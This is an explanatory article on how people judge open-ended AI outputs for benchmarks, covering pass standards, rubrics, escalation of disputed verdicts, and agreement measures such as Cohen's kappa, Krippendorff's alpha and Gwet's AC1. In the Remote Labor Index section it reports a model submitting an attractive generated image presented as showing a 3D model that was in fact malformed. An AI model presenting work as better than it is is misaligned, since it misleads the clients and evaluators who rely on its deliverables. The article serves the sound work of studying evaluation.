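# How people judge open-ended AI outputs: agreement, escalation and the reliability of pass/fail verdicts

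## What are judges asked to decide when a task has many correct answers?

An open-ended task is one that many different outputs can satisfy, so no answer key settles whether an output is correct. Examples include designing a logo, writing a travel post and arranging the furniture in a flat. Much of the work that people pay for is open-ended, and some benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems) now consist largely of such work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most from freelancers, including a job to make sound effects for a retro video game. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations.

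When a task has many correct answers, nobody can mark the outputs from a list, so people mark them by looking and listening. A judge is a person who evaluates an output, and a verdict is the judge's decision on one output, such as pass or fail. The pass rate, often a benchmark's headline figure, is the share of outputs that pass. Two competent judges can disagree about the same logo, so the pass rate depends partly on who the judges were, what they were asked and how disagreements were handled.

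### Where answer keys stop working

Many tests of AI systems have an answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard academic questions, each with one short answer or a set of options, and excludes all open-ended questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and it ends with the instruction "Answer with a number." An automated judge, which is itself a model, then checks the reply against the key and allows for harmless differences such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

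Answer keys also have faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason in physics, reports a close review of 99 questions from that exam, 16 of which had a listed answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Another question, on material fatigue, depended on a number of load cycles for which engineers have two equally standard values, so a model that chose the value not used in the key would lose the mark however well it reasoned. Faults like these can be fixed by correcting the key or stating the assumption in the question, but a request for a logo has no missing assumption that would settle its answer.

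A task is not open-ended just because its answer can be worded in many ways. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that called for long written answers, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The explanation can vary, but the year's expense in their worked answer is $7,875, and a reply with a different figure is wrong. They contrast these questions with a request for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, where two good replies might describe different beaches and have no sentences in common.

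Suppose the developer of a retro platform game sends out a brief for the sound of picking up a coin. It should last less than half a second, resemble a 1980s console, feel bright, and still be bearable after the player has heard it five hundred times. An answer key for this brief would have to be a recording, and requiring an exact match to it would reject other good sounds. Another designer's equally good sound would differ from the recording at almost every instant, and so would the same sound played a semitone higher.

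An obvious fix is to give an output more credit the closer it comes to a reference output, which is an accepted human-made solution. For text, a long-established measure, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in the reference. In an example from *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), the reference was "What's your favourite fish to cook?" and the model produced "Do you like to cook fish?", an acceptable reply that scored 0.07 out of a maximum of 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that with a single reference, BLEU is often near zero even for high-quality open-ended text. BLEU's designers intended it for translation, with several reference translations for each sentence.

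Part of this trouble comes from counting words, and measures that compare meanings avoid it. BLEURT, which uses a trained model to do this, gave the fish question 0.71. But such measures still match human judgement only partly. *Lexara-RF* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions about data in conversation and with charts, found a correlation with human judgement of 0.18 for BLEU and 0.46 for BERTScore, which also compares meanings (1 would be a perfect match). Two people then read the 36 responses for which scores with and without a reference differed most. Few contained a true error, and most were legitimate answers to requests that allowed more than one.

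Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* that one reference or a handful cannot cover the vast space of possible outputs. A generated sound can also be too close to its reference. Designers often want variations on a recording because players notice repetition, so Desbos, Bahram and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Oriented Framework for Evaluation of SFX Generation*, list near-duplicates among the typical failures of a sound generator. They also list drift, where the output no longer sounds like the same event. It takes a listener to judge how close is too close. A close match can also be unusable in logo design, where a copy of the reference with one wrong letter in the company's name would score very high on similarity.

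A reference output is still useful to a human judge. A judge who listens to a professional's coin sound learns what standard of work a client has accepted, and can then pass a quite different sound that meets that standard.

Benchmark makers still pay people to evaluate outputs in 2026, although Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes manual evaluation as time-consuming and expensive. Judging a floor plan or a 3D model properly means opening the files in professional software and inspecting them as a client would. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts this among the skills AI agents are weakest at. The Center's automated judge ranked AI systems in roughly the right order but passed far more of the newest systems' work than people did.

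### Four forms of judgement

Benchmark makers commonly ask judges one of four kinds of question, all of which can apply to the coin sound.

The simplest decision is pass/fail: the judge listens to a sound and decides whether it is good enough to use. Unless the instructions fix the pass mark, the lowest quality that counts as a pass, each judge sets their own. Suppose the sound is charming but ends in a faint click. Krumdick and colleagues told their financial experts to grade strictly, so that one wrong part failed the whole answer. Under a rule like that, the click would fail the sound, but a client who could trim it off in ten seconds might well accept it. Pass/fail verdicts are easy to count and explain, but they count a sound that barely passes the same as a superb one.

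A rating keeps that difference by placing the sound on a scale, often from 1 to 5. The meaning of each number depends on the wording of the instructions. In the guidance for listeners in *Audiobox* (2023), a paper on an audio generator, 3 means that the audio matches about half of the key elements in a written description and 5 means that it matches all of them. The guidance also tells listeners to ignore sound quality, so a crackling coin sound could properly earn a 5. People also use scales differently, and one judge may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), who had experts evaluate 150 Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, point out that an average rating therefore reflects both the paintings and the experts' rating habits.

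A rubric is a written list of criteria, each checked separately. For the coin sound, it might include length, absence of clicks, resemblance to console hardware, and whether a player would take the sound for a reward or a warning. The judge awards points for each criterion and adds them up. Some rubrics also subtract points, as those for the legal tasks in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) do for invented or irrelevant material. The great advantage of a rubric is that anyone can see afterwards where an output lost points. But the last requirement in the coin brief, that the sound should be bearable after five hundred hearings, has no obvious place in a list of criteria, and it may be what the developer cares about most. Mazeika and colleagues had this problem in their early trials, where design work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, so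 they turned to holistic judgement, a single overall verdict that is not a sum of separate criteria. Scores on separate criteria are also not fully independent, because a judge who likes a sound overall tends to be generous on all of them, which researchers call the halo effect.

In a pairwise comparison, one judge hears two coin sounds and chooses the better, sometimes with the option of a tie. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. Yang and colleagues tested this on practising lawyers, using legal documents that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order much better than their rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. That result is limited to those rubrics and that way of varying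 quality, and other rubrics might do better. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts both rate and compare the same paintings, and the comparisons also gave more consistent rankings.

Comparisons have drawbacks too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that they magnify subtle and often unimportant differences, such as tone or style. They also don't show a developer whether an output is good enough, because the better of two coin sounds may still be bad. To get an absolute level, Zhao and colleagues combined comparisons with ratings. They used the comparisons to rank the paintings, then placed that ranking on a 1–5 scale using paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on.

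### Pairwise agreement is something else

Pairwise agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same output the same verdict. It has little to do with pairwise comparison, despite the similar name. If Ana and Ben each pass or fail the same five coin sounds from an AI system, their pairwise agreement is the share of those sounds on which their verdicts match.

| Sound | Ana | Ben | Same verdict? |
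|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | yes |
| 2 | fail | fail | yes |
| 3 | pass | fail | no |
| 4 | fail | fail | yes |
| 5 | fail | fail | yes |

Ana and Ben match on four of the five sounds, so their pairwise agreement is 80%. The pair here is the two judges, neither of whom has compared one sound with another. In a pairwise comparison, the pair is two outputs, and one judge is enough. Ana makes such a comparison if she plays sounds 1 and 3 one after the other and prefers sound 1.

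Pairwise comparison and pairwise agreement are easy to confuse because a single study can use both. In GDPval, experts made pairwise comparisons between the work of AI systems and professionals on the same task. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated pairwise agreement, which is how often two experts made the same choice.

In the table, Ana passed two sounds and Ben passed one, so her pass rate is double his even though they agree on 80% of cases. Some of their agreement might also be luck, because two people who fail nearly everything will often agree even if they don't listen carefully. Chance-corrected agreement measures, such as kappa and alpha, adjust for this.

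### Reliability and validity

Ana and Ben's matching verdicts are evidence of reliability, which is how far repeated judgements of the same output agree, whether they come from different judges or from the same judge a week apart. Validity is how far a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. If every judge passed the loud coin sounds and failed the quiet ones, their verdicts would be highly reliable, but the developer would not learn whether players can stand the sound. If a judge's verdicts are unreliable and change from day to day, any one of them is a weak guide to how good the sound is, even if the judge is trying to assess the right thing.

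Yang and colleagues warn that judges who agree may have converged on surface cues only loosely connected with quality. Consistent scores from an automated judge can also differ from human judgments. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of personalised content generation, the automated judge scored each text three times with fairly consistent results, but the effects it detected did not always point in the same direction as those in the sample that people reviewed.

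Reliability is easier to check than validity because it only takes a second judgement. Checking validity requires an independent measure of quality, and an open-ended task has no answer key to provide one. Real-world outcomes seldom provide one either. Yang and colleagues considered treating the legal brief that won its case as the better one, but rejected the idea because the facts and the law can decide a case whatever the quality of the brief. Instead, they deliberately made outputs of different quality and tested whether judges could rank them correctly. A developer could do the same by adding clicks and hiss to a good coin sound and checking whether the verdicts become less favourable. This test only shows whether judges notice the faults someone thought to add, and a sound can be tiresome without having any of them.

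### From brief to published score

Sound 3, on which Ana and Ben split, illustrates the process from brief to verdict. The AI system receives the brief and produces the sound. Ana and Ben each get the brief, the sound and a professional's version for reference. They work independently, because if Ben could see Ana's verdict first, his agreement with her would be weak evidence about the sound. Ideally, neither knows which system made it. GDPval's experts received unlabelled work to hide its source, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

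A coordinator then compares the two verdicts and finds a pass and a fail. The next step is escalation, which means sending a disputed or doubtful case to further judges, a senior judge or the whole team. Sound 3 goes to a third judge, Chloe, who listens without knowing how the others voted and passes it. Combining the three verdicts into one is called adjudication. Here it is done by majority vote, as in the Remote Labor Index, so sound 3 passes.

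Other rules would have treated the same disagreement differently. The two readers in *Lexara-RF* settled their differences by discussion, which might have led Ana or Ben to adopt the other's view. Krumdick and colleagues collected three verdicts on every response and excluded a response from their experiments when the three produced no consensus or a consensus of "Not Sure".

With sounds 1 and 3 passing, the system's published pass rate is 40%. If Chloe had sided with Ben, it would have been 20%. Five sounds are far too few for a real benchmark, and among 240 projects one changed verdict moves the pass rate by less than half a percentage point. If all the judges set the pass mark higher or lower, the rate could change much more.

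## What standard decides whether an output passes?

Judges can share a pass mark only if someone states it, and one way to do that is to choose a number. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well AI models handle tasks from across the labour market, had workers with experience of the job rate the models' replies and set the threshold at a rating of 7. Analysts can then tell exactly which ratings pass, but each judge still has to decide what earns a 7.

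### The Remote Labor Index protocol

Mazeika and colleagues use work that a professional has already delivered as the standard for passing. Each project consists of a brief, input files and the human deliverable, which is the professional's finished work. The professional supplied all three, which helps to ensure that the brief and files contain enough information to do the job. In one project that the Center for AI Safety describes, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The input was a photo of the ring with a table of specifications, and the client expected a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold.

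The judge reads the brief, studies the professional's work, and then opens the AI system's files. The question is whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work, and the judge answers on a three-point scale:

1. The output satisfies the brief less well than the reference, or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The output satisfies the brief as well as the reference does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
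3. The same as 2, and the output is better overall than the reference.

A 2 or a 3 is a pass. The judge also writes a justification, and Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 of these by reason for failure. Many of the reasons had little to do with taste. 35.7% of outputs were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. Any judge would fail an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes, however the passing standard was worded. The wording matters more as outputs improve, and the best pass rate had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety.

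Judges had up to 20 minutes for each verdict and took 11.4 on average, for projects that had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. They could fail the work as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. A pass needs a more thorough look, because a fault may be in a file the judge has not opened yet. In a floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator. The picture supposedly showed the project's 3D model, but the model was untextured and malformed, which a judge could discover only by opening it.

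Before starting, judges watched training videos and read guidance on how to use the reference. If the professional's work had minor flaws or lacked something that wasn't critical, they were to forgive the same faults in the AI system's work. Mazeika and colleagues call this a "zone of acceptable error". For a few projects, judges also had notes with instructions to ignore extra features in the professional's work that the brief didn't mention.

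The scale combines two standards that can conflict: whether the output satisfies the brief as well as the professional's reference, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Suppose an AI system's coin sound is slightly duller than the reference, but the developer would happily use it. It can't be a 2 because it falls short of the reference, and it can't be a 1 because a reasonable client would accept it. The judge has to decide which standard matters more, and one who gives more weight to the client's acceptance will pass more outputs than one who gives more weight to the reference.

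### Rubrics and what they leave to the judge

The ring shows why Mazeika and colleagues gave up detailed rubrics, since substandard work could meet every criterion. A rubric based on the brief would probably cover the cut of the stone, the two colours of gold and the 3D file. The model Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because the prongs, the claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. Adding a criterion about prongs would not catch a different fault that the next ring might have. A holistic judgement lets the judge fail work for a fault nobody predicted, and it saves time because the judge can go straight to the worst problem.

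A holistic verdict depends on standards in the judge's head. A written rubric lets other people see and dispute those standards, and it can pass an expert's knowledge on to judges who lack it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for images of six objects, including a guide cane for blind people and a traditional racing boat from Kerala. In workshops, they showed images to people who knew the objects well and asked which ones were fit to show to the public, and why. They turned the features that participants agreed were essential into yes/no criteria, and passed an image only if it met all of them. They left out features that participants disagreed about, such as red reflective tape on a cane.

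The resulting rubrics contained knowledge that an outsider might not have. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for a braille notetaker, its rubric required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The criteria also showed what was wrong with the images. One image generator's pictures of the Mridangam, a South Indian drum, failed mainly because of added decoration, while pictures from the other four lacked the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone.

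Johnson and colleagues then checked whether someone else could apply the rubrics. For each object, two researchers judged the same 50 generated images. One had run the workshops and written the rubric, and the other had not worked with the participants.

| Object | Passed by the rubric's author | Same verdict from both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% |
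| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% |

For the guide cane, the two judges gave different verdicts on 18 of the 50 images. One criterion required the cane to have "sections that are a white color". The rubric's author meant that any white section was enough, but the second judge took the plural to mean at least two. Changing the words to "at least one white section" would make the author's meaning clear.

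A criterion that banned "heavy embellishment" on the saree was harder to repair. The author remembered that workshop participants had accepted a decorated border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The second judge didn't know this and failed any embellishment. The two judges agreed on this criterion for only 58% of the images, yet their final verdicts on the saree matched for 94%. An image fails if it misses any one criterion, so two judges can fail the same saree for different reasons.

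The high figures in the table are also weaker evidence of a shared standard than they seem. The author passed none of the racing boats, so 100% agreement means that both judges failed all 50. The guide cane was the best test of whether two people could agree on which images to pass, because it had far more acceptable images than any other object, and it had the lowest agreement.

The judges needed to know about the conversations behind the rubric as well as its wording. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving judges a guide with example images and advice on borderline cases. This would bring a rubric closer to the Remote Labor Index's method, which shows judges an accepted piece of work.

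Rubrics are easier to justify when their criteria are factual. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider them reasonable for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law. One task is to determine whether the data exposed in a breach are personal data under European privacy law. A judge can check the answer without imagining how a client would feel about it.

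A rubric score can also be hard to turn into a pass/fail verdict. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. A graphic that scores 65% might be nearly ready or unusable, depending on which criteria it missed.

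### Automatic tests compared with manual review

Software allows unusually explicit criteria, because programmers can write tests that a computer runs automatically. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared such tests with people's judgement in its *Research Update* of August 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all the tests written for the original human solutions 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its outputs by hand and found none that the projects could have used without changes.

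Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or related problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one usable. These are small numbers from two projects with very high standards, and the reviewers were not the maintainers who decide which code the projects accept.

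The reviewers scored each output on five yes/no criteria and failed any that missed one, although METR called this manual review holistic. The study therefore mostly compares a narrow checklist with a broader one. The fifth criterion still left room for judgement, because it covered any other problem with the code that would probably stop a maintainer from accepting it. Two of the four outputs that passed the tests had such a problem.

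In a larger study by METR (2026), four real maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Most of the changes had passed automatic tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would reject about half of the changes that passed. Their reasons ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the original problem. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

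Explicit criteria can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests written for one programmer's solution can reject a different solution that is just as valid. In METR's larger study, maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid code. However, the issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose makers had used human reviewers to screen out tests that were too strict, so the problem may be more common elsewhere.

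### Ranking an output against a professional's work

GDPval has experts rank outputs instead of judging them against an absolute pass mark. Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts in the relevant occupation a request, any files that came with it, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The experts ranked the work and explained their choices. The researchers then calculated how often each AI system's work beat or matched the human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, more than five times as long as a pass/fail verdict in the Remote Labor Index.

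With this method, judges don't have to agree on how good is good enough, because a strict judge and a lenient one can prefer the same report even if the strict one thinks neither is fit to send. But someone still has to decide whether a tie with the professional counts as success. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while a version of GPT-5.2 had won 50% and tied 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten percentage points if only wins count, and by three if ties count too. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some professional work leaves little room for improvement.

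The result also depends on who made the reference and how well they made it. An AI system scores the same for beating a professional's careless report as for beating an excellent one. GDPval's professionals had an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations, but that doesn't guarantee that each piece of work was good. Results on the Remote Labor Index also depend on the quality of the reference. Its "zone of acceptable error" lowers the pass mark when the reference is flawed. The pass mark may be high on other projects, because freelancers who sell samples of past work will probably choose their better jobs.

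Unlabelled work can still reveal who made it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names of AI models from filenames but did not change the work's style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Claude often wrote in the first person, so an expert who knew these habits could guess where the work came from. The expert might then rank it lower out of distrust of AI, or higher out of enthusiasm for it.

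Judges in the Remote Labor Index know which work is the AI system's because they compare it with a professional's work. They are also trained to spot common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images. This training should help them find real problems, but it may also make them more suspicious of the AI system's work than they would be of a person's. Because the professional's work is the standard, the protocol can't measure how often the same judges would reject the professional's work.

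METR's blind review mixed AI-written changes with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

### The judge's idea of a client

Mazeika and colleagues told judges to think like a reasonable client so that their own preferences would matter less. This instruction does rule out some reasons for a verdict. For example, a judge who hates 1980s game music can still recognise that a coin sound is what the developer ordered.

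But Ben still has to imagine the developer. A hobbyist who needs the sound tonight might accept it and trim a click off the end, while a large studio might send it back. Price could matter too, because a client might reasonably accept a plainer logo for about a hundredth of the price. In the original study, an AI output cost $2.34 on average to generate, while the median professional job cost $200. The words "as the commissioned work" suggest, but don't state, that the client is paying the usual rate. The judge also has to accept or reject the first delivery, although a real client could ask for changes.

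People can still disagree when they all imagine the same situation. In workshops on cultural objects, Johnson and colleagues asked participants to advise a company, for example one choosing images for a tourism advertisement. Participants disagreed about 33% of the images overall, ranging from 13% for the racing boat to 63% for the board game. The scenario may have reduced disagreement, but the workshops had no comparison group without it. Mazeika and colleagues' results also don't show how much the idea of a reasonable client contributed to agreement, because they revised their instructions and checked their judges' work until agreement was high enough.

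The standard isn't fixed even when the real decision-makers apply it. The maintainers in METR's study accept or reject code as part of their job, yet they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once approved. Some of those rejections may reflect the artificial setting, since the issues were old and the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks.

Brand and Burnham worry that experts may judge superficial features instead of thinking like a paying customer. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points after they prompted it to check its work for errors, including faulty layouts. The prompt also removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. A paying customer would object to black squares too, so a preference for tidy documents isn't necessarily superficial. A win rate alone can't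 show whether experts preferred an output for superficial reasons or for reasons a customer would share.

Under this instruction, much of a judge's taste therefore still affects the verdict, through the judge's idea of the client. In the Remote Labor Index, the reference output probably limits that idea more than the word "reasonable" does, because it is usually work that a real client accepted. But it shows only one acceptable level of quality, so the judge still has to guess how much worse the work could have been before the client refused it.

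## How is agreement between judges calculated?

Judges who have to guess part of the standard may guess differently, and the simplest check is their pairwise agreement. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each pass or fail 100 coin sounds:

| | Ben passes | Ben fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana passes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ana fails | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Ana and Ben both passed 30 of the 100 sounds and both failed 55, so their pairwise agreement is 85%. Ana passed ten that Ben failed, and Ben passed five that Ana failed, so Ana's pass rate is 40% and Ben's is 35%.

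### Pairwise and unanimous agreement

Now Chloe judges the same 100 sounds. All three judges pass 27 of them and all three fail 52. Another 11 sounds get two passes, and the remaining 10 get one.

Ana and Ben still match on 85 sounds, Ana and Chloe on 88, and Ben and Chloe on 85, so the average pairwise agreement is 86%. But all three judges agreed on only 79 sounds, so someone could just as truthfully report agreement as 79%.

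The figures differ because three people can't all disagree with each other when there are only two possible verdicts. If Ana and Chloe pass a sound and Ben fails it, one of the three pairs still matches. For three judges giving pass/fail verdicts, the relationship is exact:

average pairwise agreement = unanimous share + (1 − unanimous share) / 3

"90% agreement" among three judges can mean that they split on 10% of the outputs, if it is the share of unanimous verdicts, or on 15%, if it is the average agreement between pairs of judges. Three people tossing coins would average 50% pairwise agreement but would be unanimous only 25% of the time. The unanimous share tends to fall as more judges are added, because a single dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity.

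### Cohen's kappa

Ana and Ben would sometimes agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. Ana passes 40% of sounds and Ben passes 35%, so by chance they would both pass 14% (0.40 × 0.35) and both fail 39% (0.60 × 0.65). Adding these gives an expected agreement of 53%.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

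For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.68. Their agreement was 32 percentage points above the level expected by chance, out of a possible 47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be negative, but *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a statistics course page, notes that only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all outputs get the same verdict. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) calculate how often two judges agree when their verdicts are unrelated. If each passes half the cases, they agree on 50%. If each passes 90%, or each fails 90%, they agree on 82%. Raw agreement of 82% might therefore reflect careful judging or only chance.

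Kappa can be higher when one judge is more lenient than the other, even if the judges agree no more often. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares examples in which two judges match on 60 of 100 cases. When each judge says yes 60 times, kappa is 0.17. When one says yes 60 times and the other only 30, kappa rises to 0.26, because judges with these different rates of yes would match less often by chance. On a benchmark, a difference in leniency changes the pass rate, so a higher kappa of this kind is not reassuring.

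### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two judges. For larger panels, Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971 using the average pairwise agreement and a single pass rate pooled over all judges. Ana, Ben and Chloe gave 113 passes in 300 verdicts, or 37.7%. Two verdicts drawn at that rate would match 53% of the time (0.377² + 0.623²), and the judges' average pairwise agreement is 86%, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.70. Gwet (2008) explains in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that Fleiss' kappa extends William Scott's pi, an older measure that averages the two judges' pass rates, rather than Cohen's kappa. Pooling also reduces how much unequal leniency raises the score. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, it would rise only from 0.17 to 0.19.

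Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, illustrates alpha with two observers, Meg and Owen, who each label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, and two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44% of the time, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or 0.095 when calculated before rounding the 0.44. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, which is only slightly more than chance would produce.

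Alpha differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa because it treats labels as drawn from the hat without being put back. After someone draws a zero, 13 zeros remain among 19 labels, so the second label is slightly more likely to differ from the first. Fleiss' formula ignores this and gives Meg and Owen 0.05. With the 300 verdicts from Ana, Ben and Chloe, the difference almost disappears, and alpha is also 0.70.

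Alpha has the practical advantage of allowing for missing verdicts. If Chloe doesn't judge some of the sounds, the calculation uses the remaining pairs of verdicts and drops any sound that only one person judged. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends Cohen's kappa only when the same two people judge every output, Fleiss' kappa when the judges rotate but their number per output stays fixed, and alpha when that number varies. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which were not a random sample, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure such as these.

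### Scales with more than two steps

Suppose Ana and Ben also divide their passes into "good" and "superb". Their pass/fail verdicts on the 100 sounds stay the same:

| | Ben: fail | Ben: good | Ben: superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: fail | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Ana: good | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| Ana: superb | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Exact agreement is now 76%, and ordinary kappa falls to 0.55. But ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, so if Ana calls a sound superb, it makes no difference whether Ben calls it good or fails it. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) addressed this by giving partial credit for near misses.

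Researchers choose the size of the credit. Ana and Ben's weighted kappa is 0.62 if a one-step difference counts as half a full disagreement, and 0.71 if it counts as a quarter, as it does when the distances are squared. Alpha also depends on how differences are counted. In Krippendorff's example of four observers using a five-category scale, alpha is 0.74 when the categories are treated as names, 0.82 when they are treated as ranks and 0.85 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. A weighted figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the weights, which they should choose before they see the results.

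Longer scales also need more cases. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, found by simulation that valid use of weighted kappa requires 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of steps on the scale. An earlier estimate was 200.

### High agreement with a low kappa

The 100 sounds so far came from a fairly strong AI system. Ana and Ben now judge 100 sounds from a weaker one. They disagree exactly as often as before, and each passes as many sounds that the other fails, but few of the sounds are good.

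| | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 30 | 5 |
| Only Ana passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail | 55 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected agreement | 53% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, and statisticians call it the kappa paradox. By chance alone, Ana and Ben would disagree on 47 of the stronger system's sounds but only 22 of the weaker system's. They actually disagreed on 15 for each system, which is about a third of the disagreements expected by chance for the stronger system and about two thirds for the weaker one. The weaker system's counts come from an example that Shankar and Bangdiwala analyse, with pass and fail swapped.

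Cohen's kappa can differ even when the percentage of agreement is the same. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives two tables for a pair of rheumatologists reading 46 radiographs, with 83% agreement in both. Kappa is 0.63 in the table where they see the disease progressing in 37% of cases, and lower in the table where they see it progressing in 80%.

Many people see this as a defect in kappa. One remedy is prevalence-adjusted kappa, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993. It fixes expected agreement at 50% whatever the pass rate, so the formula simplifies to twice the raw agreement, minus 1. Ana and Ben's raw agreement is 85% on both systems, so they score 0.70 on both. But this score is raw agreement on a different scale, so anyone who knows the 85% learns nothing new from it. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin wanted researchers to report it alongside measures of how unevenly the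 verdicts split between pass and fail and how much the judges differed in leniency. Shankar and Bangdiwala say researchers often don't report several indices together.

Gwet has a deeper objection, that kappa defines chance agreement incorrectly. In his main example, two judges sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. Both say yes for 118 people and they disagree about the other 7, so they agree on 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet argues that a match is due to chance only if at least one judge was guessing, and that judges guess on only some cases. Kappa's correction treats every verdict as a possible guess.

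Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. Nobody can observe how often judges guess, so Gwet estimates the share of cases with guessing as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. This share is 100% when half the outputs pass and close to zero when nearly all pass or nearly all fail. A judge who guesses between two options matches the other judge half the time, so expected agreement is half this share, or 2p(1 − p). For his 125 people, AC1 is 0.94. For Ana and Ben, it is 0.72 on the stronger system and 0.81 on the weaker one, whereas kappa is lower on the weaker system.

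Gwet tested kappa and AC1 on simulated judges who guessed 5% of the time and were otherwise always right, in a population where 95% of people had the trait being judged. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability on average, and AC1 was less than 1% below it. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 should be expected to come closer, because Gwet defined "true reliability" using the same theory of guessing that produced AC1.

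They also point out that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two unrelated judges with the same pass rate would *disagree*. They find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement, and doing so has strange results. If two judges each pass 90% of cases, the lowest agreement they can have is 80%. At that minimum, AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Or suppose Ana and Ben each pass ten of 100 sounds at random, without listening to any of them. They would agree on about 82 sounds, and their AC1 would be about 0.78.

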